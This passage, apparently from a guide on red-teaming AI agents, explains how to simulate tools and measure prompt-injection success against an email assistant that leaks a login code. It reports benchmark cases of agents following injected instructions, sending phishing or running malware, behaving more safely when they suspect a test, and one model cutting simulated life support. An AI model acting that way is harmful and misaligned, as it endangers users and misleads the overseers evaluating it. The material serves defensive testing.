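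The Clean Code Blog (2014) counts simulators as fakes, because both follow rules and give different results for different data. But in research on agents, "simulator" often means a language model that writes the tool's replies. Testers also use recordings, which are real replies saved from an earlier run. *Good to Go* (2026) traces this practice to program debugging and to web testing, where engineers call the saved files "cassettes".

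For the email assistant's mail tool, the options look like this:

| Double | What the assistant receives | What stays fixed | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stub | A prepared reply, such as the same inbox every time | All replies | A search for one sender returns the whole inbox |
| Mock | A prepared reply, or an error after an unexpected call | The replies and the expected calls | The test fails because the assistant opened the messages in another order |
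| Fake | A reply computed from a stored mailbox | The starting state and the rules | The rules leave out something the real service does, such as spam filtering |
| Model-based simulator | A reply written by a language model | The tool's description and perhaps some starting data | The reply contradicts an earlier one or differs between runs |
| Recording | The real service's reply from an earlier run | The recorded replies | The assistant makes a call that nobody recorded |

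For attack tests, a spy is usually more useful than a mock because it logs every message for the red team to judge later. A mock set up to check for one message containing the whole login code would miss a leak split across two messages. The red team could also use a stub that returns errors on purpose, which Meszaros calls a saboteur, to see whether the assistant tries again after the mail server rejects its first attempt to send the code.

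Meszaros warns that testers who are new to stubs often replace part of the system they mean to test. This is easy to do with agents. For example, if the company's mail tool requires the user's confirmation before sending to a new address, replacing it with a stub that always returns "sent" removes one of the defences the attack would have to get past.

### Calls that nobody recorded

A recording is the most faithful double, but only for the calls the agent made during the recorded run. Suppose the red team recorded run 3, in which the assistant listed the inbox, opened every message and sent the code to the attacker. If the assistant begins a new run by searching for "urgent", the recording contains no reply to that search.

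Agents often change their calls even when they reach the same result. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) compared repeated runs on invented financial cases. In a task about faulty data records, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but it called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. Matching canned replies to calls regardless of order would solve part of this problem, but on 44% of cases the three runs didn't use the same set of tools. These figures compare only the tools' names, so the share of cases with identical calls can't be higher and is probably lower. Khatchadourian concludes that a tester who uses canned replies needs an explicit rule for unmatched calls.

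Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Firefly*, measured how often such a rule comes into play. They recorded calls to 993 real tools and used the recordings in place of the live services to train and test a small model. During testing, the model and its trained versions made 124,765 calls, with these results:

| Result of the call | Share |
|---|---|
| It matched a recorded call exactly and got the recorded reply | 33.1% |
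| A language model judged it equivalent to a recorded call and returned the recorded reply | 18.4% |
| A language model wrote a new reply based on similar recorded ones | 13.8% |
| A language model rejected it, and the agent received an error | 34.7% |

Only a third of the calls matched exactly, even under favourable conditions. Lu and colleagues had built the tasks from recorded calls and kept only tools that need no login and store no data between calls. A mailbox, by contrast, needs a login and stores data between calls.

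The strictest rule is to stop the run at the first unmatched call. This suits debugging because it keeps invented data out of the run, but it can badly distort a success rate. Suppose the recording contains one send call, half of the leaking runs word that message differently, and the harmless runs make only recorded calls. The test harness would discard half of the leaking runs and none of the harmless ones, so a true leak rate of 40% would appear as 25% (0.2 / 0.8).

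Returning an error for an unmatched call, as *Firefly* does, lets the run continue, but the assistant may conclude that the mail server is down and give up. An unmatched call isn't necessarily a mistake, since about 24% of calls in *Firefly*'s successful runs departed from the recorded solution.

Approximate matching works well when two searches differ only in a plural. It is dangerous for actions, because two email addresses that differ by one letter can belong to different people. A red team could allow approximate matches for calls that only read data and require exact matches for calls that send, pay or delete.

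A stateful fake can take over when the recording has no reply. It computes a reply from its own copy of the mailbox, so it can handle a new search or a reworded message. But somebody has to program it, and its mailbox has to reflect everything that has happened in the run so far. Otherwise the assistant may try to answer a message it has just read and find that the message doesn't exist.

Letting a language model write the missing reply takes the least programming, but it adds a second source of randomness. Suppose the simulator leaves the attacker's message out of the inbox in a quarter of runs. An attack that works 40% of the time with a complete inbox would then appear to work 30% of the time. Fixing the agent's seed wouldn't make these runs repeatable, because the tool's replies would still vary. The test harness should at least save every invented reply, so the red team can see what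 the agent read.

### Language models as tools

Researchers first used model-written replies to avoid building tools or to replace broken ones. In ToolEmu, a language model emulated the tools, so researchers could study risky actions without touching real accounts. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (Habdank, 2026) lists ToolEmu among earlier tests of harmful agent behaviour.

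Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) built *StableToolBench* because an existing benchmark, ToolBench, depended on thousands of online services, and only 44.4% of their calls to those services still worked. Their replacement server first checks for a saved reply. If it has none, it calls the real service, and if that fails, it uses GPT-4 Turbo to generate a reply from the tool's documentation and up to five real examples. A later version, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025), uses a model trained to imitate more than 7,000 real services.

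The original server saves every reply, including the invented ones, so a repeated call gets the same reply. This removes most of the extra randomness but also preserves any mistake in the first reply. A red team shouldn't copy the server's second step, because if the assistant tried to send the login code and the server had no saved reply, the call would go to the real mail service.

Language models are much better at imitating tools that read data than tools that change it. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the current state of an environment, a tool's code and a call to that tool. The models had to predict the tool's reply and any changes to the state. When the call should have changed nothing, they got the state right at least 99% of the time. When it should have changed something, they got the state entirely right only 10% to 23% of the time. Accuracy depended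 heavily on the number of changes, and with five changes no model was right more than 4% of the time.

These scores probably understate how well the models would do in practice. A prediction counted as wrong if a single field differed, even a timestamp that nobody could know without running the code, and the models ran without extended reasoning in the main tests. A more serious problem for red teams is that a model can give the correct reply while getting the state wrong. On calls with three or more changes, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of their failures.

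A simulated mail tool could fail in the same way. It might return "message sent" without adding anything to the sent folder. If the success check relies on that folder, it will record a leak as a harmless run. The log of tool calls is safer evidence, because the test harness writes it and the simulator can't change it.

Simulated replies may still be good enough to show whether an agent completed an ordinary task. *Gecko* (2026) compared a language model judge's verdicts on runs with real and simulated tools. The judge recognised 96.7% of successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones, and 87.5% of failures with both. That is a modest loss, but the tasks involved no attacker. The comparison also measured whether the judge had enough evidence, not whether an agent would make the same choices with both sets of tools.

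### Fakes that copy real services

For a service with a lot of state, such as email, a coded fake is usually the better choice. The most extensive current example is DTap, a platform of simulated services from Chen and colleagues. Its tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Their names, descriptions, inputs and reply formats match those of the official version, or of a widely used community version if no official one exists, so a red team can connect an agent to the simulated Gmail in much the same way as to the real one.

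The simulated services follow fixed rules, so the same call from the same state has the same effect. Chen and colleagues used them to build 3,876 attack tasks, each with its own program that checks the final state, such as whether a payment went through. Indirect attacks succeeded between 17.7% and 55.7% of the time across eight combinations of agent and model. Agents were more vulnerable in communication services such as Gmail than in financial ones such as PayPal.

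Chen and colleagues dismiss AgentDojo as static, with injections placed in hardcoded tool outputs. This is a little unfair, since AgentDojo's tools do read and change a shared state, but DTap is closer to the products people use. They argue that such close copies allow results to transfer to real services, which is plausible for the parts they copied. But a matching reply format can't show that Gmail's spam filter would have delivered the attacker's message, or that a real inbox would look like the synthetic one.

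*MCP-Persona* (2026) describes a way to test simulated tools against records of calls to real ones. The researchers reconstructed the state before each recorded call, loaded it into their coded version of the tool and compared the replies. Without the reconstruction, a simulated tool could fail just because it lacked a user who existed in the real account. On two measures of text similarity, the coded tools scored about three times as high as a baseline, which tended to return generic error messages instead of the real service's specific ones.

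A red team could run the same check on its fake mailbox without using a model. It would load the same messages into the fake mailbox and a real test account, send the calls from its recorded runs to both, and compare the replies. The calls should include some that fail, such as a message to an invalid address, because an assistant may respond differently to "recipient blocked by policy" than to "error".

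### Cut-point replay

Recordings are most useful when a developer wants to change one part of an agent and keep the rest fixed. *Chronicle* places a boundary at each point where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step, and saves the input and output at every boundary during a run. Besides full replay, it offers cut-point replay, in which the developer runs chosen boundaries live with new code while the others return their saved outputs.

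The saved outputs are numbered, so the second call to the model gets the second saved model output. If the agent reaches a replayed boundary more or fewer times than in the original run, the replay stops with an error. This check catches an extra loop or a missing retry, but it doesn't catch reordered calls or changed arguments if the counts stay the same.

Chawla and Koul, who built *Chronicle*, tested it on six recorded failures. In one, a customer asked for a trade of about $1,000. The model entered 1,000 as the number of shares, and the tool sold shares worth about $190,000. The other five were a refund calculated from an order number, a payment in the wrong currency, an email to too many people, a payout to a substituted account and the deletion of a production file. For each failure, Chawla and Koul wrote a repaired tool with a safeguard, such as a limit on the value of a trade.

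The cut-point test replayed the model's first output and then ran the tool live. In the trading example, this gave the tool the same bad instruction as before. The original tool carried it out and failed the test, while the repaired tool blocked it and passed. The results followed the same pattern in all six cases, and harmless edits to the repaired tools didn't cause false alarms.

Chawla and Koul compared the cut-point tests with tests that stubbed every boundary. The fully stubbed tests returned the recorded unsafe result without running the tool, so they failed the repaired code as well as the faulty code in all six cases. Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools to see which ones each kind of test would detect. The cut-point tests detected 51 and the fully stubbed tests detected none. Of the 141 undetected changes, 110 had no effect that any test built from these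 recordings could detect, and the other 31 changed details that the tests were designed to ignore. No undetected change let the recorded unsafe action through, although some might let through a slightly different one.

The 20 identical repetitions of each failure show that the replay software works, but not that it would capture everything in a run with a real language model. The six agents in this benchmark used a fixed program in place of a model from the start. Each agent also had only three steps, with no loops or retries, and *Chronicle* can't yet record tool calls that run in parallel.

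To test a new version of the email assistant's send tool that blocks unknown addresses, the developer could replay the model's decision in run 3 to send the login code. This is a good regression test because a pass would show that the tool now stops this call. To measure how often the model still attempts the call, the red team has to run the model live, and the model may then make calls that are not in the recording.

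### Attacks that look too easy or too hard

A test double often makes an attack look easier than it is because it leaves out obstacles. A fake mailbox may have no login that expires, no spam filter and no confirmation before the first message to a new address. The test may also give the attacker too much information. Dziemian and colleagues ran a competition that used a mixture of prepared and model-written tool outputs. They let participants read the whole preceding conversation, and they describe their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

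If the assistant asks before it sends the code, the test also needs a real or simulated user to answer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real users with 31 language models simulating users. The simulated users were too easy to work with, which inflated the agents' success rates on ordinary tasks. Their feedback was uniformly positive, while real people expressed dissatisfaction. Such a simulated user might approve a suspicious message that a real one would question, which would make the attack look more dangerous than it is.

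Doubles can also make an attack look harder than it is. If every ordinary message in the inbox is two bland lines long, the attacker's message will stand out. The model may also notice that it is in a test and behave more carefully. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, looked for signs of this in the models' written reasoning. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test and in 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models also behaved unsafely less often when they seemed to suspect a test.

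That comparison doesn't prove that suspicion made the models safer, because the tasks that look most like tests may also be the ones with the most obvious dangers. Suspicion was also uncommon, appearing in 6% of the episodes in which a model controlled a robot step by step, although most of these came from DeepSeek's model. If suspicion made 6% of a model's episodes about 15 percentage points safer, the overall rate would change by about one point. The effect could be larger if models often suspect a test without writing it down.

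Habdank's experiment shows that a model can recognise a simulation and still do what the attacker wants. An agent ran the life support of a simulated lunar base, and an attacker used messages attached to its incoming data to try to persuade it to switch the equipment off. Although Habdank worked hard to remove cues that gave the simulation away, in 75% of episodes Grok 4.7 called its surroundings a simulation before the attack began, compared with 7% for Grok 4.6. In six episodes, Grok 4.7 had instructions in its system prompt to treat the attacker's channel as its own assignment. It cut life support in all six, and had already mentioned a simulation in five.

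Six episodes are too few to show whether recognising the simulation made Grok 4.7 more or less willing to comply. It could have made the model more willing, since a model that believes nobody can be hurt has less reason to refuse. A red team therefore shouldn't assume that test awareness always makes an agent look safer. Where the provider makes the model's reasoning available, the team can search it for remarks about being in a simulation and report how often they occur. It can also remove obvious clues, such as a sender called "attacker" or a login code of 123456.

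### Choosing the tools for a test

The best choice depends on what the red team wants to learn. To find out what went wrong in run 3, the team should use replay, which gives the developer the same run every time and uses almost no resources. The replay should stop if the agent makes a call that has no match in the recording, because an invented reply could lead the developer to investigate a problem that never happened.

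To estimate how often the attack works, the red team should run the live model against a stateful fake. The fake can answer calls that didn't occur in earlier runs, and the team can reset it to the same mailbox for each of hundreds of runs. A model-based simulator is a reasonable substitute for a tool that only reads data, if the test harness saves the simulator's replies, but a poor one for the send tool.

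The red team should then check both kinds of double with a few live or nearly live runs. Meszaros similarly recommends at least one test without a double for ordinary software. In these runs, the red team could use the company's real assistant and a real mail service, with a dummy login code and test accounts at both ends so that a leak would harm nobody.

Suppose the attack succeeds in 80 of 200 runs with the fake mailbox and in none of 10 live runs. If the live success rate were also 40%, ten failures in a row would happen only about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰), so the fake is probably missing an obstacle. The red team could look for it by adding one real component at a time, such as the spam filter or the confirmation step. Four successes in the 10 live runs would be reassuring but would not confirm the 40% rate, because they would be compatible with live rates from about 12% to 74%.

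Even a few live runs can reveal errors in a simulated tool that hundreds of simulated runs would repeat. The red team should save the real service's replies and compare them with the recorded and simulated ones. For example, if the real mail tool now shows a warning beside messages from unknown senders, the recordings and the simulated tool are both out of date, and the leak rate measured with the simulated tool may no longer apply to real users.

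## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

A run of the email assistant leaves several records, including the prompts that reached the model, the tool calls it made, the mail tool's replies and the messages in each mailbox. An attack can appear to succeed in one record and fail in another. The red team therefore has to decide which event counts as a success, and then who or what judges whether it happened.

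### Four stages of success

*TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured an attack at four stages. The attack delivers a genuine tool result from one task to an agent working on another, without injecting any text. For example, an agent that should cancel order 2941 receives the status of order 1837. The paper recorded whether the misplaced result reached the agent, whether the agent attempted a wrong action, whether the software that carries out the actions accepted it, and whether the final state was wrong.

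The same stages suit a prompt injection. Suppose the records of the email assistant's 20 runs look like this:

| Stage | Evidence | Runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's text reached the model | The saved prompts | 18 | 90% |
| The assistant tried to send the code to the attacker | The log of tool calls | 11 | 55% |
| The mail tool accepted the call | The tool's reply | 9 | 45% |
| The code arrived | The attacker's test mailbox | 8 | 40% |

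The assistant never opened the attacker's message in 2 of the 20 runs. In 11 of the other 18, it tried to send the email the attacker wanted. A filter in the mail tool rejected 2 of those emails and another bounced, so 8 were delivered. A report could call any of several percentages the attack success rate. The share of all runs in which the email was delivered (40%) is the best measure of harm to users. The share in which the assistant tried to send it (55%) tells the developer more about the model, because the filter and the bounce came after the model had made its choice. The share of attempts among the 18 runs in which the assistant opened the message (61%) shows how well the model resists text it has read.

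The choice of stage matters most when a developer adds a defence. Zhi and colleagues tested three defences on an agent built on GPT-5.5, and no trial with a defence ended in a wrong final state. One defence kept the misplaced result from reaching the agent, so the agent never attempted a wrong action. The other two let the result through, and the agent attempted the wrong action in 80% to 100% of trials before the defence blocked it. The difference between 0% and 80% is too large to be chance, even with only about ten trials per figure, but the final-state rate does not show it.

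*RedTeamCUA* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on agents that operate a computer, reports both an attempt rate and an attack success rate. A red team that can report only two numbers should probably report these.

### Checking calls and final states

A program can look for success in the agent's tool calls or in the state those calls leave behind. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests how well agents write such programs, treats the two as separate kinds of verifier. For the email assistant, a call check would look for a send call containing the attacker's address and the login code. A state check would look for the code in the attacker's test mailbox.

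Small details can make either check wrong. If the program accepts any message to the attacker's address, it will count a reply refusing to share the code as a successful attack. If it looks for the exact six digits, it will miss a code with a space in the middle or one written out in words. A call check that examines only the send tool will also miss leaks by other routes, such as a forwarding rule the assistant sets up in the user's mailbox.

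*REDAgentBench* (2026) ran 1,661 attack cases against agents with sandboxed email, banking, browser, workspace and file services. Judging harm from the transcript gave rates 7.7 to 11.7 percentage points lower than checking the state of the environment. The benchmark's average attack success rate was about 66%, so if those gaps are typical, someone who read only transcripts would miss roughly 12% to 18% of the successful attacks.

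An agent's words can also mislead a judge. In 18% of the confirmed harmful actions in *REDAgentBench*, the agent had already stated the rule or restriction that applied. A judge who stopped reading at "I shouldn't share login codes" would record the run as safe.

The usual state check compares a snapshot from before the run with one from after it. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses three such checks for each attack on nine simulated websites. The first tests whether the agent completed the user's task. The second tests whether the attacker's goal was met, and this condition must be false before the run and true after it, so that a leftover from an earlier run can't count as a success. The third detects recovery, where a harmful change appeared during the run but was gone by the end.

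If the agent changes an account setting and then restores it, it makes sense to count the run as a failed attack. This doesn't work for a leaked code, because the attacker still has the code even if the agent notices the mistake and deletes the message from its sent folder. To decide whether a code leaked, the red team should check the attacker's test mailbox or the mail server's delivery receipt, neither of which the agent can edit.

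A state check also fails when a simulated tool reports success without changing anything. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes this problem in MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated health records. When an agent tries to change a record, the test harness checks the format of the request and returns a success message, but no record changes. MedAgentBench's developers documented this as a deliberate simplification, and their grader scores the request rather than the records.

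Running both checks and reading every run where they disagree would catch most of these errors. The red team can also test its checks before using them, as *VerifierBench* does with hidden cases whose correct verdicts are known. For the email assistant, a dozen hand-made cases would help a lot, including a plain leak, a code written in words, a refusal addressed to the attacker, and a leak left over from an earlier run.

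### Model judges and human reviewers

Some outcomes are hard to check with a program, such as whether the assistant's summary hid the leak from the user, or whether it gave the attacker useful hints without the code itself. A language model can judge these cases from a written description. In *AgentRedBench* (2026), each scenario includes a plain-language success criterion that the judge reads word for word, such as whether the agent sent an email to a particular address.

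That criterion is quick to write, but it doesn't specify whether a rejected message counts as sent, and a program would apply it more reliably. A model judge is more useful for questions that require interpretation. *OpenAgentSafety* divides the work roughly this way, combining rule-based checks with a model judge to detect both overt and subtle unsafe behaviour.

Model judges often disagree with one another. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, had two widely used judges score the same 5.27 million responses to jailbreaks (attempts to make a model comply with requests it should refuse). The gap between the judges' results varied, reaching 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models. These judges scored text rather than tool calls, so agent tests with a clear final state should be easier to score consistently.

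Beyer and colleagues recommend that people check a sample of about 100 verdicts for any new attack or defence. They note that human reviewers make mistakes too. People are slow, and a reviewer who has read fifty harmless inboxes may skim the next one. But a person can notice problems the criterion doesn't cover, such as the assistant sending the code to the wrong colleague.

The sample has to include runs that the judge labeled harmless, because reviewers who read only the reported successes can find false alarms but not missed leaks. Reviewers should also read each run without seeing the judge's verdict, since knowing it may influence their own.

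### Runs without a verdict

Sometimes it's impossible to tell whether an attack succeeded. Zhi and colleagues exclude trials with empty responses, infrastructure failures or blocks by the model's provider, rather than counting them as successful defences. Excluding provider blocks is reasonable in a study of how models behave, but a red team testing a finished product should probably count them as failed attacks, because the provider's filter also protects real users.

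The results of *REDAgentBench* for one model, Qwen-plus, in three scaffolds show how much such runs can matter:

| Scaffold | Harmful runs | Reported rate | Share of all 1,661 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 1,162 | 69.9% | 70.0% |
| OpenClaw | 1,001 | 66.6% | 60.3% |
| Codex | 1,014 | 61.1% | 61.0% |

OpenClaw's reported rate fits about 1,503 runs, so about 158 cases apparently had no usable result. OpenClaw would look slightly safer than Codex if all of those cases were harmless, but its rate would be 69.8%, almost the same as Hermes's, if all were harmful. The ranking of the scaffolds therefore depends partly on how runs without a verdict are counted.

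### How judge errors change the rate

Let *a* be the true attack success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes. Out of all runs, a share *a* are real successes, and the judge counts TPR × *a* of them. The other 1 − *a* are failures, and the judge adds FPR × (1 − *a*) of those by mistake. On average, the measured rate is

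expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

This assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every run of a given system.

Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show how a judge can make two equally vulnerable systems appear to differ. In their example, attacks on both systems succeed half the time, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the runs on each.

| | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | True rate | Expected ASR |
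|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 50% | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46% |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 50% | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60% |

The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge, which misses more successful attacks on system A and marks more failed attacks as successes on system B. More runs wouldn't remove the gap, and it can't be seen in the judge's overall accuracy.

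Judges behave differently depending on which system they are evaluating. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier finding that two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response for harmful output, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and attack method.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. Suppose the email assistant's true leak rate is 40% and the red team uses a judge with system A's error rates. The expected measured rate is 40% (0.76 × 0.4 + 0.16 × 0.6), which is correct even though the judge misses about a quarter of the leaks. If the developer then reduces the true rate to 5%, the judge will report 19% (0.76 × 0.05 + 0.16 × 0.95). The fix removed seven eighths of the leaks, but the measured rate fell by only about half. Even after a perfect fix, this judge would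 report leaks in 16% of runs.

Some researchers try to reduce false alarms by using more than one judge. *X-AgentRed* (2026) counts a harmful outcome only if Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both confirm it. Suppose each of two judges had a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10, and their errors were independent. Requiring both to agree would give a TPR of 0.81 and an FPR of 0.01. At a true rate of 40%, the measured rate would average 42% with one judge and 33% with the pair.

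Requiring two judges to agree gives a less accurate estimate of the success rate than using one judge, but each reported success is more likely to be real. About 14% of the single judge's reported successes would be false alarms, compared with 2% of the pair's. Requiring agreement is therefore better suited to finding real attacks than to measuring how often they work. In practice, two language models probably share some mistakes, so the reduction in false alarms would be smaller.

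### Correcting for judge error

If the red team knows the judge's error rates, it can solve the formula for the true rate:

a = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system B this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 50%, and for system A (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 50%. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges. The red team estimates the TPR and FPR from a calibration set of runs that people have labelled.

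The correction becomes unstable when the TPR and FPR are close, because it divides by their difference. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, calls this difference J and notes that the variance of the corrected rate grows in proportion to 1/J². If chance shifts the measured rate by 4 points, the corrected rate shifts by about 7 points when J is 0.6 and by 40 points when J is 0.1. At J = 0, the judge flags successful and failed attacks equally often, so no formula can recover the true rate from its verdicts.

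The corrected rate can be negative. If a judge with an FPR of 0.16 and a TPR of 0.76 flags 12% of runs, the formula gives about −7%. A negative rate only means the leak rate is too low to distinguish from the judge's false alarms.

Having few leaks in the calibration set adds further uncertainty. If reviewers label 100 randomly chosen runs of an assistant that leaks in 5% of runs, they will find about five leaks, and each one the judge misses will lower its estimated true positive rate by about 20 percentage points. Adding known leaks from other tests would help, as long as they resemble the ones the judge will have to classify.

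Calibrating a judge on one system and reusing the result for another is also risky. Fiedler tested this with judges that graded exam answers, not attacks. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Applying one model's error rates to both produced a confident estimate that wrongly ranked the worse model higher. Correcting with another system's error rates can therefore do more harm than using the judge's raw results.

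Fiedler found that another method, PPI++, worked better with weak judges. It starts from the rate in the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust it. Suppose reviewers read 50 of 200 runs and find leaks in 40%, while the judge flags 44% of those 50 runs and 48% of the other 150. The simplest version adds the 4-point difference between the judge's two rates to the reviewers' 40%, which gives 44%. PPI++ multiplies the adjustment by a factor chosen to reduce the variance, so an uninformative judge has little influence on the result. But it needs human labels for each system, so it saves less work than reusing one calibration.

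For the plain email attack, it would be simpler to avoid the correction by having a program search the attacker's mailbox for a unique dummy code. This check should have a TPR near 1 and an FPR near 0, at least if it can also detect codes that are split up or written in words.

### Asking the judge ten times

Because of sampling, a model judge can give different verdicts on the same run. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied this with four jailbreak methods and two judges from Meta's Llama Guard series, which are models trained to classify text as safe or harmful. Their metric, Consistency for Attack Success, counts an attack prompt as successful only if all *k* verdicts are "harmful":

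ASR(k) = prompts with k harmful verdicts out of k / all prompts

With *k* = 1, this is the ordinary attack success rate. Raising *k* from 1 to 10 reduced the rate by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. The rate for one attack method, PAIR, fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attack methods stayed the same.

When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0, the drop disappeared, and ten verdicts gave the same rate as one. Raising the temperature to 1 lowered the rate by 15 to 54 points. The largest fall was for an attack called Crescendo, from 86% to 32% when it needed ten harmful verdicts. (The paper's introduction instead describes a higher judge temperature as inflating the single-verdict rate, but the detailed results report these falls.)

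The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The five target models were open-weight with fairly limited safety training, and three had only about a billion parameters. The results section mentions a set of ten prompts, but the appendix gives the number as 1,000. With ten prompts, one changed verdict moves the rate by 10 percentage points.

Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single verdict overstates attack success by 12 to 24 points. Their results show that many verdicts were unstable, but not that the unstable ones were wrong. Requiring unanimity also removes real successes. If a judge recognises a leak 95% of the time, all ten verdicts will identify it only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A majority vote would almost always keep that leak, so it is better for estimating a success rate.

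The metric also differs from the every-time rate, which is the probability that all of several runs succeed. The judge probably gave all ten verdicts on the same response, because the drop vanished at a judge temperature of 0, and new responses from the target model would have caused some variation even then. Judging run 3 of the email assistant ten times may settle whether it was a leak, but it can't show whether the attack would work again in run 21.

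Consistency also doesn't make a judge accurate. Suppose a judge at temperature 0 sees only the assistant's final message, an ordinary summary of the morning's mail. It will call the run harmless all ten times, even if the login code is already in the attacker's mailbox. Monteuuis and colleagues cite a finding by Schwinn and others that model judges did only slightly better than a coin toss on average when scoring adversarial attacks. A judge that weak has a J close to 0, and setting its temperature to 0 would make its mistakes repeatable but not less frequent.

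## Estimating an attack success rate from repeated runs

Suppose the red team runs the attack 20 times and confirms 8 leaks by checking the attacker's test mailbox after each run. The 40% success rate is still only an estimate for one inbox, and an attacker who can try several times has a higher chance of succeeding at least once.

### Three rates from the same runs

The single-attempt rate is the probability that one run of the attack succeeds. With c successes in m runs, the estimate is c/m, here 8/20 or 40%. The at-least-once rate, or pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. The every-time rate, or pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed.

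If each run independently succeeds with probability p, the at-least-once rate over k runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k and the every-time rate is p^k. Putting the observed 40% into these formulas gives biased estimates. Suppose the true rate is 50%, so the every-time rate for two runs is 25%. A team that makes two runs will see two leaks a quarter of the time, one leak half the time and none a quarter of the time. Squaring the observed rate gives 100%, 25% and 0% in these cases, which averages 37.5% instead of the correct 25%.

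The unbiased estimators count groups of recorded runs instead:

at-least-once = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

every-time = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Bjarnason and colleagues used both formulas in their study of coding agents. They credit the first to a 2021 paper by Mark Chen on code generation and the second to the agent benchmark τ-bench.

The red team's 20 runs contain 1,140 possible groups of three. In 220 of these groups, no run leaked, and in 56, all three did. The at-least-once rate for three attempts is therefore 1 − 220/1,140, or about 0.81, and the every-time rate is 56/1,140, or about 0.05.

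The single-attempt rate (40%) is the risk to a user who asks for one summary. The at-least-once rate (81%) matters to an attacker who can send a message on three nights. The every-time rate (5%) matters to someone who needs the attack to work on demand, such as a red team that has to demonstrate it at three meetings. The assistant has a 19% chance of staying safe on all three nights, not 95%, so a low every-time rate shouldn't reassure the developer.

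The estimators work only when k is no larger than m, and they are crude when k is close to m. At k = m, the at-least-once estimate is 100% if any run succeeded and 0% otherwise. For example, 1 leak in 20 runs gives an estimate of 100% for 20 attempts, but an attack with a true success rate of 5% per attempt works at least once in 20 attempts only 64% of the time. A team that wants to estimate success over 20 attempts needs many more than 20 runs.

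### When 25 attempts raise the rate only to 80%

In the January 2025 test by CAISI of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trying each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The average covered five injection tasks:

- sending a harmless email to a stranger
- downloading and running a malicious program
- sending a login code to a stranger
- sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day
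- copying out the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom.

If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the chance that all 25 would fail would be 0.43²⁵, less than one in a billion, so the average success rate over 25 attempts should have been almost exactly 100%. The 20-point shortfall must come mostly from cases where the attack almost never works. An attack with a 10% single-attempt rate would succeed at least once in 25 attempts 93% of the time, but one with a 1% rate would do so only 22% of the time.

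Four tasks with a rate of 71% and one with a rate of zero would produce both of CAISI's averages. The real pattern is probably less simple, but CAISI reports that some tasks succeeded far more often than the average and others far less. The tasks also differed in how much harm they could do. The malicious program had a high success rate and could give an attacker control of the user's computer, while the harmless email would have affected the user very little.

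Bjarnason and colleagues' results on ordinary coding problems show the same effect. In their own scaffold, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of problems per attempt. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have solved 99% at least once in five attempts and 10% all five times. The actual figures were 76.2% and 49.1%. Differences in difficulty between scenarios lower the at-least-once rate and raise the every-time rate, so an evaluator has to calculate both for each scenario and then average each rate across scenarios.

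This also limits the earlier calculation that an attack with a 40% success rate, sent every night, has less than a 3% chance of going a week without a leak. It holds if the targeted user's rate is 40%. If 40% is an average over users, half at 80% and half at zero, only about half of the users will suffer a leak, however long the attacker keeps trying.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used these differences to predict the results of many attempts from a few. They studied jailbreaks, and assumed that the success probabilities of different harmful requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that have resisted every attempt then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of attempts. A small α means that many requests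 have success probabilities close to zero. This gives a simple way to extrapolate from n attempts to N:

rate after N attempts = 1 − (1 − rate after n attempts) × (n/N)^α

If attacks have succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 84%. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the attack that works better on the first attempt doesn't always stay ahead. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method started behind another but overtook it within 15 attempts.

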